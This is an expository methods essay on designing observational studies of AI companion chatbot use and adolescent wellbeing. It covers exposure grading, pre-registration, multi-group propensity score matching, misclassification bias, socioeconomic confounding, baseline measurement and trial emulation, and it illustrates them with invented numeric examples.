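Stanford's news story about the study, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), claims more than the data support. It also reports that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small networks. But in the paper, the association between intensity and wellbeing was more positive for people with small networks (a slope of 0.36 at one standard deviation below average network size) than for people with large ones (0.14 at one standard deviation above).

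Grading exposure differently can reverse the direction of its association with loneliness. Sahandi and Banks sorted their 467 adults into five profiles according to how close and rewarding their relationship with the AI was and how useful they found it. The most bonded group was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point scale, and the most detached group was the loneliest, at 4.05. Weekly hours had no significant association with loneliness. People in the bonded group may be counting the chatbot as company when they answer questions about loneliness.

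### A grading scheme

A study of adolescents needs to grade exposure by both how much they use chatbots and what they use them for. The scheme below assumes a device log that records typed text for the 56 days after baseline, with wellbeing measured afterward. "Companion content" means any message that seeks emotional support, friendship or romance, or that is written in character as part of a role-play.

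| Grade | Chatbot use per day, on average | Days with companion content | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Under 30 minutes | 0 or 1 | Uses ChatGPT for homework |
| Light | Under 30 minutes | 2 or more | Confides in ChatGPT for ten minutes a night |
| Heavy | 30 minutes or more | Under a quarter of days of use | Drafts a novel on Character.AI |
| Heavy with companion content | 30 minutes or more | A quarter or more of days of use | Talks to a Replika boyfriend for an hour a day |

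The 56-day window is a compromise, because a week could capture only a passing burst of curiosity, and over a year the adolescent's changing mood would alter the behaviour being graded. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, examines how emotional support turns into attachment, so a longer study should grade each period separately. An adolescent whose keyboard was off for much of the window should not receive a grade.

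Requiring at least two days of companion content for the light grade protects against labelling errors. Suppose software wrongly finds companion content on 2% of ordinary days. Among pupils who do homework with ChatGPT on 20 days, a one-day cut-off would wrongly place about 33% in the light grade, and a two-day cut-off about 6%.

A threshold of thirty minutes a day for heavy use amounts to three and a half hours a week, enough to displace sleep or time with friends. It is far above typical use in Aura's data. It also matches a boundary between two answer choices in Zhang and colleagues' question about daily time, so researchers could compare results. If the log counts only time spent typing, the threshold should be lower, and researchers could set it by comparing typing time with full screen time in a small group. They could instead define heavy users as the top tenth, which guarantees a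 usable number of them, but the cutoff in minutes would then differ between studies.

The cut-off of a quarter is not established in the literature. It keeps a novelist who occasionally complains about her day out of the top grade, but researchers should repeat the analysis with cut-offs of one tenth and one half. There is a stronger reason for having two heavy grades, since both groups spend a lot of time on a screen, some of it late at night. If adolescents in both grades do worse than similar non-users by the same amount, companionship is probably not what harms them.

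The weakest part of the scheme is the light grade, which groups a girl who confides every night with a boy who vented twice in two months. A large enough study could split this grade by number of days, but most studies will struggle to fill even the existing four grades.

### Why the grades must come first

Researchers should write down the exposure grades, with the date, before they look at any outcome. They may first look at how minutes of use are distributed, because the distribution contains no information about harm. But if they can see depression scores while choosing between cut-offs of 20, 30 and 45 minutes, they can, without meaning to mislead, choose the one that gives the most striking difference.

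If chatbots have no effect and a researcher makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring cut-offs put mostly the same people in the same groups, so the real chance would be lower than 40% but still well above 5%. In the Character.AI study, the change with intensity was significant on one of three measures. Zhang and colleagues reported all three. If they had reported only the significant one, readers could not have known how fragile the finding was.

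### Matching more than two groups

When a study compares only users and non-users, researchers can match adolescents on the propensity score, which is the estimated probability of being a user given their measured baseline characteristics. If the study divides use into four grades of exposure, each adolescent has four such probabilities, one for each grade.

Some studies avoid the problem by merging the grades of use into two groups at a single cut-off. Lopez and Gutman (2017), in *Estimation of causal effects with multiple treatments*, a review of matching methods, warn that this loses information and statistical power and can leave confounding in place. With only two groups, researchers also cannot tell which level of use does the harm.

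In pairwise matching, researchers keep the grades of exposure and treat each comparison as a separate study, matching light users with non-users, then heavy users with non-users, and so on. This method is simple and is enough for studying whether heavy companion use harmed the adolescents who engaged in it. However, the results are hard to compare with each other because each one describes a different group.

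Suppose any companion use, light or heavy, adds 2 points to the depression score of an isolated adolescent and nothing to anyone else's. If 30% of light users and 80% of heavy users are isolated, perfect pairwise matching gives an effect of 0.6 points for light use and 1.6 for heavy use. It looks as if more use does more harm, but in this example the amount makes no difference to anyone. (Loneliness that came before use can produce a rising gradient even when chatbots do no harm at all.)

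To compare the grades fairly, researchers need adolescents who are alike across all of them. The generalised propensity score is the full list of a person's probabilities, one for each grade. Lopez and Gutman show why a single probability isn't enough with an example that carries over to three grades:

| | None | Light | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adolescent A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Adolescent B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
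| Adolescent C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

All three have a 30% chance of being non-users, so matching on that probability would treat them as equivalent. But A has the background of a typical light user and C has that of a typical heavy user, so a difference in their later wellbeing could come from those backgrounds.

Combining pairwise matches doesn't fix this. In a simulation with three groups and two background characteristics, Lopez and Gutman matched a reference group to each of the other two separately and kept the members who found a match in both. After matching, the reference group resembled one comparison group only on the first characteristic and the other only on the second. The two comparison groups still differed from each other by about 0.7 standard deviations on both characteristics.

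Their own method, vector matching, works in steps:

1. Fit a model that estimates each adolescent's probability of every grade from baseline characteristics.
2. Drop anyone whose probability for some grade lies outside the range found in all the groups, then fit the model once more.
3. To match two grades, sort adolescents into clusters with similar probabilities for the remaining grades.
4. Within each cluster, match adolescents who also have similar probabilities for the two grades being compared.

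Scotina and Gutman (2018), in *Matching Algorithms for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments*, developed further algorithms for matching more than two groups, and in their simulations all of them made the groups more alike than they were before matching. However, the result applies only to adolescents who could plausibly have ended up in any grade of companion use. The loneliest heavy users are the most likely to be excluded, because they may have no counterparts among the non-users.

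When the grades have a natural order, such as none, light and heavy, researchers can use a model for ordered outcomes to summarise someone's tendency towards heavier use in one number, and match on that. This shortcut doesn't suit the four-grade scheme, because the novelist in the heavy grade spends more time with a chatbot than a light user but gets less companionship from it.

*Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* (2015) describes another approach, which estimates the average outcome under each grade of exposure separately by matching only on the probability of that grade. This is valid as long as researchers compare the averages and not the individual matches. The paper also includes the caveat that none of these methods adjusts for unmeasured characteristics.

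### One word for many treatments

Even within one grade of exposure, adolescents use companion chatbots differently. Statisticians usually assume that each person has a single potential outcome under each exposure. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that this assumption fails when one label covers several versions of a treatment that affect the same person differently. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives a medical example, breastfeeding. Mothers who start may continue for one week or many months, with or without formula.

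The versions of chatbot use vary at least as much. A heavy user may be flirting, grieving or role-playing a fantasy adventure, with a character that urges her to see her friends or one that begs her to stay. Exposure also depends on the software. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 3,532 people and varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship. Two boys who spend the same number of minutes on different apps may get very different doses of this relationship-seeking.

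When an exposure grade combines different kinds of chatbot use, its estimated effect is an average that depends on how many members use each kind. Suppose that confiding in a chatbot for an hour a day adds 3 points to a depression score and an hour of fantasy role-play adds nothing. If 30% of the top grade confide and the rest role-play, the average effect is 0.9 points. If 60% confide in another sample, it is 1.8 points. The two studies would report different effects even though each kind of use had the same effect in both.

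VanderWeele and Hernán show that the effect of an exposure can have a definite meaning even when the exposure has several versions, including versions that researchers create by splitting a continuous exposure in two. That meaning depends on the mix of versions, so a study should report which apps and themes make up each grade of exposure, and how many minutes adolescents spent on each.

### When the grade is wrong

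Researchers will assign some adolescents the wrong exposure grade, however carefully they define the grades. A girl without a companion app may use one on a friend's phone, and the logs from a boy's tablet may include his sister's chatbot conversations.

When a study compares companion users with non-users, random errors in classifying adolescents into the two groups shrink the estimated effect towards zero, so a study that finds no harm may have missed a real one. Suppose that after perfect matching, true users average 7 on a depression scale and true non-users average 5, so the effect is 2 points. If 20% of those classified as users are really non-users, 10% of those classified as non-users are really users, and the errors are unrelated to mental health, then the group classified as users averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 and the group classified as non-users averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 =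 5.2. The estimated effect falls to 1.4 points.

Errors are more serious when they are related to wellbeing. If the girl is on her friend's phone because her parents noticed she was miserable and deleted the app, her score raises the non-users' average and hides harm, just as when heavy users switch off the keyboard. The bias can also go the other way. When exposure is measured by questionnaire, an unhappy teenager may remember as emotional support the same chats that a cheerful one would call messing about. Unhappy teenagers would then be overrepresented among those counted as users, and the study could find harm where there is none.

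With more than two grades, even random errors can exaggerate an effect. If heavy companion use adds 3 points and light use adds nothing, but 20% of the adolescents in the light grade are really heavy users who chat mostly on a school laptop, light use appears to add 0.6 points. A threshold then looks like a steady rise, and parents might worry about a level of use that does no harm.

Researchers can estimate how common these errors are by asking a sample of participants, in confidence, whether they use chatbots on other people's devices and whether anyone else uses theirs. With the error rates from the two-group example, they could divide the estimate of 1.4 by 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 and recover the 2 points, provided the errors are unrelated to wellbeing.

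Even when exposure is graded correctly, matching assumes that one adolescent's use doesn't affect another's wellbeing, but friends affect each other all the time. If a girl's best friend spends every evening with a Replika companion and stops calling, the girl may become lonelier without ever opening the app. She is correctly classed as a non-user, but her score no longer shows how she would have felt if nobody around her had used a chatbot, so comparing users with her understates the harm. Drawing non-users from other schools would reduce this problem, but those schools may differ in other ways that affect wellbeing.

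## Matching on demographics and family socioeconomic status

Once researchers have graded exposure, they can look for non-users who resemble the heavy users. Most datasets include age and sex, and many include some measure of family income or parents' education, so researchers often match on these first. An invented example shows what this matching can do when family status is the only confounder.

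A study follows 1,000 adolescents, 400 from poorer families and 600 from richer ones. In the poorer group 15% use companion chatbots heavily, compared with 5% in the richer group, and the rest don't use them. A year later, 25% of the poorer non-users and 15% of the richer non-users have low wellbeing, meaning a score below a fixed cut-off. Heavy use adds 5 percentage points to the risk in both groups.

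| | Heavy users | Of whom low wellbeing | Non-users | Of whom low wellbeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorer families | 60 | 18 (30%) | 340 | 85 (25%) |
| Richer families | 30 | 6 (20%) | 570 | 85.5 (15%) |
| All | 90 | 24 (26.7%) | 910 | 170.5 (18.7%) |

(The half-person comes from working with expected numbers.)

The raw gap between heavy users and non-users is 7.9 points before rounding, but heavy use accounts for only 5 of those points. The other 2.9 arise because two-thirds of the heavy users come from poorer families, compared with 37% of the non-users. To remove those 2.9 points, a researcher pairs each of the 60 poorer users with a poorer non-user and each of the 30 richer users with a richer one. Of the 90 matched non-users, 60 × 0.25 + 30 × 0.15 = 19.5, or 21.7%, can be expected to have low wellbeing. The gap is now 26.7 − 21.7 = 5.0 points, which is the true effect.

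### Choosing the characteristics

A real study has more characteristics to match on and fewer pairs that match exactly. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, divides matching into four stages: deciding what counts as a close match, matching, checking the quality of the matches, and analysing the outcome. Researchers should finish the first three without looking at the outcome, for the same reason that they should fix the exposure grades in advance. Working this way lets them redo the matching as often as they like and keep the version in which the groups are most alike.

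Stuart advises researchers to match on too many characteristics rather than too few, because leaving out a confounder biases the result, while including a characteristic unrelated to wellbeing reduces precision only slightly. Some studies have matched on 50 or even 100 characteristics. If a sample is too small for that, the characteristics that best predict the outcome should come first.

Mediators are unsafe to match on, so a girl's school grades are suitable only if they date from before she started using a chatbot.

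### From exact matching to the propensity score

Exact matching pairs people who are identical on every chosen characteristic. This works when the list is short. Five ages, two sexes and two levels of family status make 20 kinds of adolescent, so 910 non-users would supply an average of about 45 of each kind. Adding four regions, five ethnic groups and three types of school makes 1,200 kinds, which is more than the number of adolescents in the study. Stuart cites a 1947 book in which groups of 671 and 523 people produced just 23 pairs that matched exactly on six characteristics. Coarser categories help, such as income bands instead of exact income, but the number of kinds still multiplies with each added characteristic.

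Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, showed that researchers can match on a single number instead. The propensity score is

e(x) = Pr(Z = 1 | X = x)

where Z is 1 for a heavy user and 0 for a non-user, and x is the list of someone's measured baseline characteristics. Nobody knows the true score in an observational study, so researchers estimate it, usually by logistic regression:

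ln[e / (1 − e)] = β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × sex + β₃ × family status + …

The left-hand side is called the logit of the score. The invented example has only one characteristic, family status. The score is 0.15 for every poorer adolescent and 0.05 for every richer one, so matching on the score is the same as matching on family status.

With more characteristics, very different people can have the same score. Suppose that 100 thirteen-year-old girls from poorer families and 100 sixteen-year-old boys from richer families all have a score of 0.10, and that ten of the girls and ten of the boys become heavy users. Girls then make up half of the heavy users and half of the others. Matching on the score might pair a girl with a boy, but the two groups as a whole still have the same mix of sex, age and family income. Rosenbaum and Rubin prove that, among people with the same score, the characteristics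 used to calculate it have the same distribution in both groups. Their proof does not cover any other characteristics.

Researchers can avoid the most mismatched pairs by combining exact matching with propensity scores. They might require an exact match on sex and family income band, and use the propensity score for everything else. Matching exactly on sex also lets them estimate the effect separately for girls and boys.

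### Pairing within a caliper

In nearest-neighbour matching, the most common method, researchers pair one user with the non-user who has the closest score, set the pair aside and repeat with the next user. The order can matter, because an early user may be paired with the only good match for a later one. Software can instead search for the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Stuart cites evidence that this search picks much the same non-users but pairs them better, so it makes little difference to a comparison of group averages.

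The nearest non-user may still be a poor match, so researchers can set a caliper, the largest distance they will accept between a user and a non-user. Users with no non-user within that distance go unmatched. A narrower caliper makes the pairs more alike but leaves fewer of them, which reduces bias but increases random error. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means* (Austin, 2010) tested 50 widths on simulated datasets of 10,000 people and recommends 0.2 standard deviations of the logit of the propensity score. When at least some of the characteristics were continuous, calipers of about that width gave the lowest overall error and removed at least 98% of the bias. When every characteristic was a yes-or-no variable, the width hardly mattered. The simulations contained no hidden confounders, so researchers with real data should not expect to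 remove 98% of all bias.

If the logits in a study have a standard deviation of 0.8, the caliper is 0.16. A user with a 15% chance of heavy use could then match any non-user whose chance is between about 13% and 17%.

Researchers must also decide how many non-users to match with each user. Adding the second- and third-nearest non-users reduces random error, but they are less similar to the user than the nearest one is. Stuart suggests matching several to one when non-users outnumber users by more than about three to one, and in the invented example the ratio is ten to one. With one match each, the estimate of 5 points has a standard error of 6.4 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.5 to 17.5. Using five matches each reduces the standard error only to about 5 points, because there are only 90 heavy users.

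To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, a study with single matches would need about 1,150 heavy users. At the rates in the example, that means recruiting nearly 13,000 adolescents. With five matches per user, about 720 heavy users and 8,000 adolescents would be enough. Most of the datasets that combine usage logs with family background are far smaller than this. (TECHWISE aims for 1,000 participants.)

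When few non-users resemble the chatbot users, researchers can match the same non-user to more than one user. This keeps the pairs similar, but the result may depend on a few people, so Stuart advises counting how often each non-user is matched.

### Checking balance

After matching, researchers check whether the groups really are alike. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which they calculate for each characteristic:

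d = (mean among users − mean among non-users) / standard deviation among users

For a yes-or-no characteristic, the mean is a proportion p and the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)]. In the example, the share from poorer families is 0.667 among users and 0.374 among non-users. Dividing the difference by the users' standard deviation gives d = (0.667 − 0.374) / 0.471 = 0.62 before matching. After matching, d is zero. Some researchers instead divide by a standard deviation that averages the two groups, which gives 0.61 before matching. *The effect of smoking on latent hazard classes of metabolic syndrome* gives the full formula for this version.

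There is no agreed limit for d. *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* cites one guideline of 0.10 and another of 0.25. Stuart also gives 0.25, but as the largest difference that a later regression can reliably correct. Without that correction, 0.25 would be too lenient for the example. The share from poorer families would still differ by 12 percentage points, which would add 1.2 points of bias to a true effect of 5. A d of 0.10 would add about half a point.

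Groups with similar averages can still differ. If half the users are 13 and half are 17, while every matched non-user is 15, d for age is zero. Researchers therefore compare variances too. Stuart's guideline is that the ratio of the two groups' propensity score variances should be between 0.5 and 2.

Stuart warns against calling the groups balanced because a significance test gives a p-value above 0.05. If a researcher discards half of the non-users at random, the test becomes less likely to find a significant difference, although the groups are no more alike than before.

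### Estimating the effect on users

The simplest estimate of the effect on users is the average outcome among matched users minus the average among their matched non-users. Researchers usually add a regression on the same baseline characteristics to adjust for any small differences that remain, and Stuart cites a long line of work in which matching and regression did better together than either alone.

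Matched studies should also report who went unmatched. Dropping users who have no similar non-user changes whom the result describes, though dropping non-users who resemble no user does no harm. Suppose that 15 of 90 heavy users have no similar non-user, and that heavy use raises their risk of low wellbeing by 15 points but raises the risk of the other 75 by only 3 points. The true average effect on users is (15 × 15 + 75 × 3) / 90 = 5 points. The matched study would report 3 points because it would leave out the adolescents whom the chatbot harmed most.

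Readers need to know which users could not be matched, as well as how many. Stuart suggests describing the excluded people by one or two characteristics where possible. A statement such as "We could not match heavy users under 14 from the poorest families" is more useful to a parent or a regulator than a range of propensity scores.

### What has to be true

Rosenbaum and Rubin state two conditions under which a matched comparison gives the right answer on average. Together they call them strong ignorability:

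(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ Z | x  and  0 < e(x) < 1

The first condition is that there is no hidden confounding. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so among adolescents with the same measured characteristics, those who become heavy users must not already have been heading for better or worse wellbeing than those who don't. For example, two fifteen-year-old girls may both come from poorer families, but one turns to a Replika companion because her parents are divorcing. If the study has no record of the divorce, it will treat the girls as interchangeable, and the condition fails. The matched data can't reveal this failure because they don't show how the first girl would have fared without the chatbot.

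The second condition is overlap, which means that every kind of adolescent must have some chance of being a heavy user and some chance of not being one. Stuart gives the example of a study in which all adolescents who use drugs heavily also drink heavily, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the two. The same problem would arise if every heavy user of companion chatbots in a sample also spent half the night on TikTok. Researchers can at least check overlap in the data by plotting the scores of users and non-users side by side.

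Estimating only the effect on users requires weaker assumptions. The first condition has to hold only for Y(0), and there must be non-users who resemble each kind of user, but some non-users may resemble no user.

Rosenbaum and Rubin also assume that the exposure is well defined and that one adolescent's use doesn't affect another's wellbeing. If either assumption fails, matching on different baseline characteristics won't fix the problem.

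### Measuring family status

Socioeconomic status is harder to measure than age or sex. Many teenagers don't know their family's income, and many parents won't disclose it. Income also changes from year to year, and the same income supports a family of three better than a family of seven. Parents' education is more stable and most adolescents can report it, but it doesn't capture the drop in income when a parent loses a job.

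Schools and governments hold other indicators, such as records of free school meals, which researchers can often get without asking the family. But these records don't distinguish a family just above the eligibility threshold from a wealthy one, and some eligible families never apply. In the United States, many schools in poor areas give free meals to every pupil, so the records are useless for comparing pupils within those schools. A postcode is even easier to get and can be linked to official deprivation statistics, but it describes the neighbourhood, and rich and poor families may live on the same street.

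Researchers can also ask adolescents directly. *Perceived Financial Strain and Adolescent Mental Health*, a study of 11- to 19-year-olds in South Tyrol, Italy, combines parents' education with a question about the burden of rising prices and the Family Affluence Scale, which includes questions about cars, bathrooms and holidays. Of the 2,554 participants, only 1,598 had complete data on both the affluence scale and the price question. A matched study that dropped the other 37% might lose a disproportionate number of struggling families. As an alternative, Stuart describes filling in the missing values with estimates and adding an indicator of missingness to the propensity score model, so that the groups also have similar patterns of missing answers.

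A depressed fifteen-year-old may judge her family to be worse off than her cheerful brother does. Matching adolescents on their answers about how their family is coping financially therefore also matches them slightly on mood, which probably helps as long as they answered before they started using a companion chatbot.

The invented example in the table below shows how much confounding can remain after matching on a crude indicator of family socioeconomic status. Researchers match on a different indicator in each row, and its errors are unrelated to chatbot use or wellbeing.

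| What researchers match on | Gap after matching | Share of the bias removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.9 points | 0% |
| Postcode, which classifies 70% of poorer and 70% of richer families correctly | 7.5 points | 15% |
| Free school meals, which half of poorer families and no richer families receive | 6.8 points | 39% |
| An index of several indicators, which classifies 90% of each correctly | 6.1 points | 62% |
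| True family status | 5.0 points | 100% |

Matching on an indicator that is right 70% of the time removes hardly any of the bias. In the free school meals row, users and matched non-users receive free meals at exactly the same rate, so d is zero, but the gap is still 1.8 points too large. The error comes from the "no free meals" group, where half of the users but only 23% of the non-users are from poorer families.

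For the same reason, it would be a mistake to rely much on family status as a stand-in for unmeasured characteristics. Matching on measured characteristics also balances unmeasured ones to the extent that the two are correlated, which is why Stuart argues that the assumption of no hidden confounding is often more reasonable than it sounds. But the correlation has to be strong to remove most of the bias. In the table, postcode and true family status have a correlation of 0.39. If parental support were correlated with family income about as weakly, matching on income would leave most of the bias from parental support in place.

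A good study would collect income, parents' education and at least one measure of hardship, and enter them separately in the propensity score model, because each can identify disadvantaged families that the others miss. Including all three has few drawbacks.

### How much this matching can achieve

For a yes-or-no characteristic, the bias that matching can remove is roughly the product of two differences:

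bias = (share among users − share among non-users) × (difference in outcome that goes with the characteristic)

In the example, the bias is (0.667 − 0.374) × 10 points = 2.9 points. If either difference is zero, the bias is zero, and matching on the characteristic does not change the estimate on average.

Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* found that boys and girls used chatbots at similar rates and mostly for the same things. If the same is true of heavy companion use, matching on sex will remove very little bias, no matter how much more depressed girls are than boys. Ethnicity could matter more, at least in the United States, where 21% of Black teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten Hispanic or White teenagers.

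With family income, even the direction of the bias depends on the product. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) reports results from the same survey by household income. Quartz gives its figures for chatbots of any kind, which 56% of teenagers used in households with incomes below $30,000 and 66% in those with $75,000 or more. ChatGPT follows the same pattern, at 52% below $75,000 and 62% above it, according to Dataconomy. But Character.AI was twice as popular below $75,000, where 14% of teenagers used it. (Daily AI use among American adults is also more common at higher incomes and levels of education, as HealthDay (2026) reports.)

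If poorer adolescents have lower wellbeing to begin with, a raw comparison will exaggerate the harm from Character.AI and understate the harm from ChatGPT. Replacing the invented 15% and 5% with 14% and 7% reduces the bias in the worked example from 2.9 points to 1.9. If the invented rates are reversed, so that 5% of poorer and 15% of richer adolescents are heavy users, the raw gap is only 2.5 points, half the true 5-point effect. Matching on family status recovers the true effect in each case.

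How researchers define heavy use also affects how much matching on income matters. One in five teenagers in households with incomes below $30,000 told Pew that they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households with incomes of $75,000 or more. A study that graded exposure by minutes alone could therefore count many poorer teenagers as heavy users because they use chatbots for homework. Matching on income would then matter a good deal, even if income were unrelated to companion use.

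The closest study of a companion-like chatbot found no clear link between family status and chatbot use. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) surveyed 303 adolescents at five secondary schools in Flanders in August and September 2023, a few months after Snapchat gave all its users a chatbot called My AI. Of these adolescents, 69.8% said they had messaged it at least once. They reported family status by placing their family on a ten-rung ladder from the worst-off families in society to the best-off. Neither family status nor gender significantly predicted who had used My AI, but age did. The odds of never having used it rose by 39% with each year of age.

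This is weak evidence that family status doesn't matter. Vanhoffelen and colleagues point out that most of their participants placed their families high on the ladder, with an average of 7.35 and a standard deviation of 1.31, which left little variation to study. Their estimate is also imprecise. Based on the published standard error, each rung up the ladder could lower the odds of never having used My AI by 14% or raise them by 32%. If two adolescents' families were four rungs apart, the better-off adolescent's odds of being a non-user could be anywhere from about half to three times the other's. The income gap that Pew found for Character.AI would fall well within that range. The study also counts anyone who has used My AI even once as a user, and heavy companion use may follow a different pattern.

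However, My AI was more popular with younger adolescents, whereas in Aura's data the use of generative AI apps rises steeply with age. Depressive symptoms also tend to become more common during the teenage years, so leaving age out would bias the two comparisons in opposite directions. Avoiding this bias is reason enough to match on age, which is easy to record accurately.

An experiment with university students gives some idea of how far demographic matching falls short when people choose for themselves. In *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, Shadish, Clark and Steiner randomly divided 445 students into two groups. They randomly assigned each student in the first group to a short training session in mathematics or vocabulary, and let students in the second group choose between the two. Everything else was the same, so the researchers could compare the estimated effects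 among students who chose with a randomised benchmark.

Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 4.01 points in the randomised group and by an apparent 5.01 points among students who chose their training. The 1-point bias presumably arose because students who like mathematics chose mathematics. For vocabulary training, the figures were 8.25 and 9.00. Shadish and colleagues then tried to remove the bias with propensity scores, grouping students with similar scores instead of pairing them. Scores built from sex, age, marital status and ethnicity removed 17% of the bias for mathematics and 30% for vocabulary. When the scores used every measured variable, including earlier test results, experience of the two subjects and anxiety about mathematics, various propensity score methods removed between 58% and 96% of the bias.

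The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the evidence of any bias at all was borderline. A fifteen-minute lesson is also very different from a year with a chatbot. But the scores built from demographics alone easily passed balance checks that covered only those demographics, even though many of the other characteristics remained unbalanced. Researchers who had not measured those characteristics would not have known about the imbalance, and this problem applies directly to matched studies of companion use.

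The choice of characteristics also mattered more than the choice of method. Ordinary regression with the full set of characteristics removed 84% to 94% of the bias, about as much as propensity scores did. According to *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio*, matching on the score remains one of the most common ways to adjust for confounding, though researchers still argue about its merits. For studies of companion use, that argument matters less than measuring characteristics more closely tied to why adolescents start, such as their mood and loneliness beforehand.

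## Measuring wellbeing before use begins

How an adolescent feels now is one of the best predictors of how she will feel next year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed adult Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. The standardised coefficient linking earlier to later wellbeing was 0.75, so someone one standard deviation below average in the first survey would on average be about three-quarters of a standard deviation below average in the second. After the researchers included earlier wellbeing, the coefficients for age, gender and relationship status were all 0.04 or smaller.

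Suppose that adolescents who are about to start using a companion chatbot already score 2 points worse on a depression scale than non-users of the same age, sex and family background. If three-quarters of that gap persists, they will score 1.5 points worse a year later even if the chatbot does nothing. Matching users with non-users who had similar depression scores before use began addresses this gap.

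A wellbeing score from before use begins also reduces the number of participants a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 390 adolescents in each of two groups. If earlier and later scores correlate at 0.75, adjusting for the earlier score removes 56% of the variance in the outcome (0.75²), so about 170 in each group are enough.

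Baseline wellbeing has to be measured before the adolescent first uses a chatbot. For example, a girl might have a depression score of 6 when she starts talking to a Replika companion, and the chatbot might raise it to 9 within three months, where it stays. If researchers enrol her in month four, they will record a baseline of 9 and match her with a non-user who also scores 9. If neither score has changed a year later, they will wrongly conclude that the chatbot had no effect, because their baseline already includes the 3-point increase it caused.

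### New users and a start date

A new-user design avoids this problem by following people from the day they start. It also includes people who later quit, whom a study of established users would miss. Suppose 100 adolescents start using a companion, which raises the depression scores of 40 of them by 4 points and doesn't change the others'. The average effect is 1.6 points. If 30 of those 40 feel worse and delete the app within three months, a study that enrols current users in month four will find 70 people, only 10 of whom were harmed. The average effect among those 70 is about 0.6 points, even if the researchers know everyone's score from before they started. The bias would go the other way if contented users got bored and left while unhappy ones stayed.

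To identify new users, researchers need a period with no companion chatbot use before the start date. The date an adolescent opened a Character.AI account isn't enough, because they may have spent the previous year on PolyBuzz. Six months of device data without companion content would be better evidence, and researchers can also ask the adolescent about earlier use.

Non-users have no first day of use, so researchers have to give them a start date. If a girl starts using a chatbot on 10 March, they can match her with a girl who has not started by then, using the latest wellbeing score each gave before that date. They can repeat the matching every week or month, so the same adolescent may be a non-user in March and a new user in June.

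If researchers count as non-users only those who never start using a companion chatbot during the study, they select people on what happens to them later. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and 10 of 100 matched non-users become depressed in the spring for unrelated reasons and then start using one. At the end of the year, their depression scores average 14 and the other 90 average 6, so the full group averages 6.8, as do the chatbot users. If researchers drop the 10, the non-user average falls to 6.0 and chatbot users appear to be 0.8 points worse off. But if chatbots are harmful, keeping people who start later means that some of the non-users will also have been harmed, and the estimate of harm will be too small.

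Researchers can also choose a comparison group that has just started something else. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and immune checkpoint blockade in solid tumors* compares cancer patients taking a common type of antidepressant with those taking benzodiazepines, a type of sedative. All of them had depression or anxiety, so their reasons for treatment differed less than they would between treated and untreated patients. A chatbot study could compare adolescents who start using a companion with adolescents who start playing a new game alone on their phones, since both groups may have empty evenings or something to escape from. The result would be the effect of the companion relative to the game, so if the game is harmful too, the study will understate the harm from the companion.

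An adolescent starts using a chatbot on one day, but the scheme for grading use as light or heavy needs 56 days of data. The baseline score must come from before the first of those days, because a score from the last day could already reflect harm. Even an earlier score doesn't capture later events, such as a parental separation in the third week that may lead a boy to become a heavy user. This is a problem when a study compares heavy users with light users, but not when it compares everyone who starts using a chatbot with similar adolescents who don't.

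### Emulating a trial

In an emulated trial, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run and then follow it as closely as they can with observational data. For companion chatbots, the main parts might look like this:

| Part of the protocol | Randomised trial | Emulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility | Aged 13 to 17, no companion use in the past six months | The same, checked in a device log and by asking |
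| Groups | Start using a companion, or go without one | The same |
| Assignment | At random | By the adolescents' own choice, followed by matching on prior wellbeing, age, sex and family background |
| Time zero (start of follow-up) | The day of assignment | The day of first use, or the same day for the matched non-user |
| Outcome | Depression score 12 months later | The same |
| Main comparison | Groups as assigned, even if people later switch | Groups as they stood at time zero, even if people later switch |

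The two columns differ substantially only in assignment. The emulation uses matching in place of randomisation, so hidden confounding remains as much of a threat as in any other observational study. The protocol does prevent mistakes that would be hard to make in a real trial, such as measuring the baseline three months after treatment began. Researchers now have a reporting checklist for these studies, called TARGET.

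*Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* emulates a trial of diets among Australians aged 70 and over. Because depression can change what people eat, its sensitivity analyses exclude participants who already had clinically relevant depressive symptoms at time zero or were taking antidepressants. A chatbot study could use the same exclusions to remove adolescents who turned to a companion because they were depressed, but the analysis would then provide no evidence about them, and they may be the ones most at risk.

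*How work hours affect well-being* uses data on 24,579 adults to estimate what their average wellbeing would be if everyone worked ten hours more, or ten hours less, than they actually did. A study of companion chatbots could similarly estimate average wellbeing if every adolescent user cut back by half an hour a day. This would suit a dataset with few new users, though it would not show whether starting to use a companion is harmful.

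### AI use and depression in American adults

A team led by Roy Perlis used a cross-sectional survey and an emulated trial to study AI use and depression in American adults, and the two methods gave different results.

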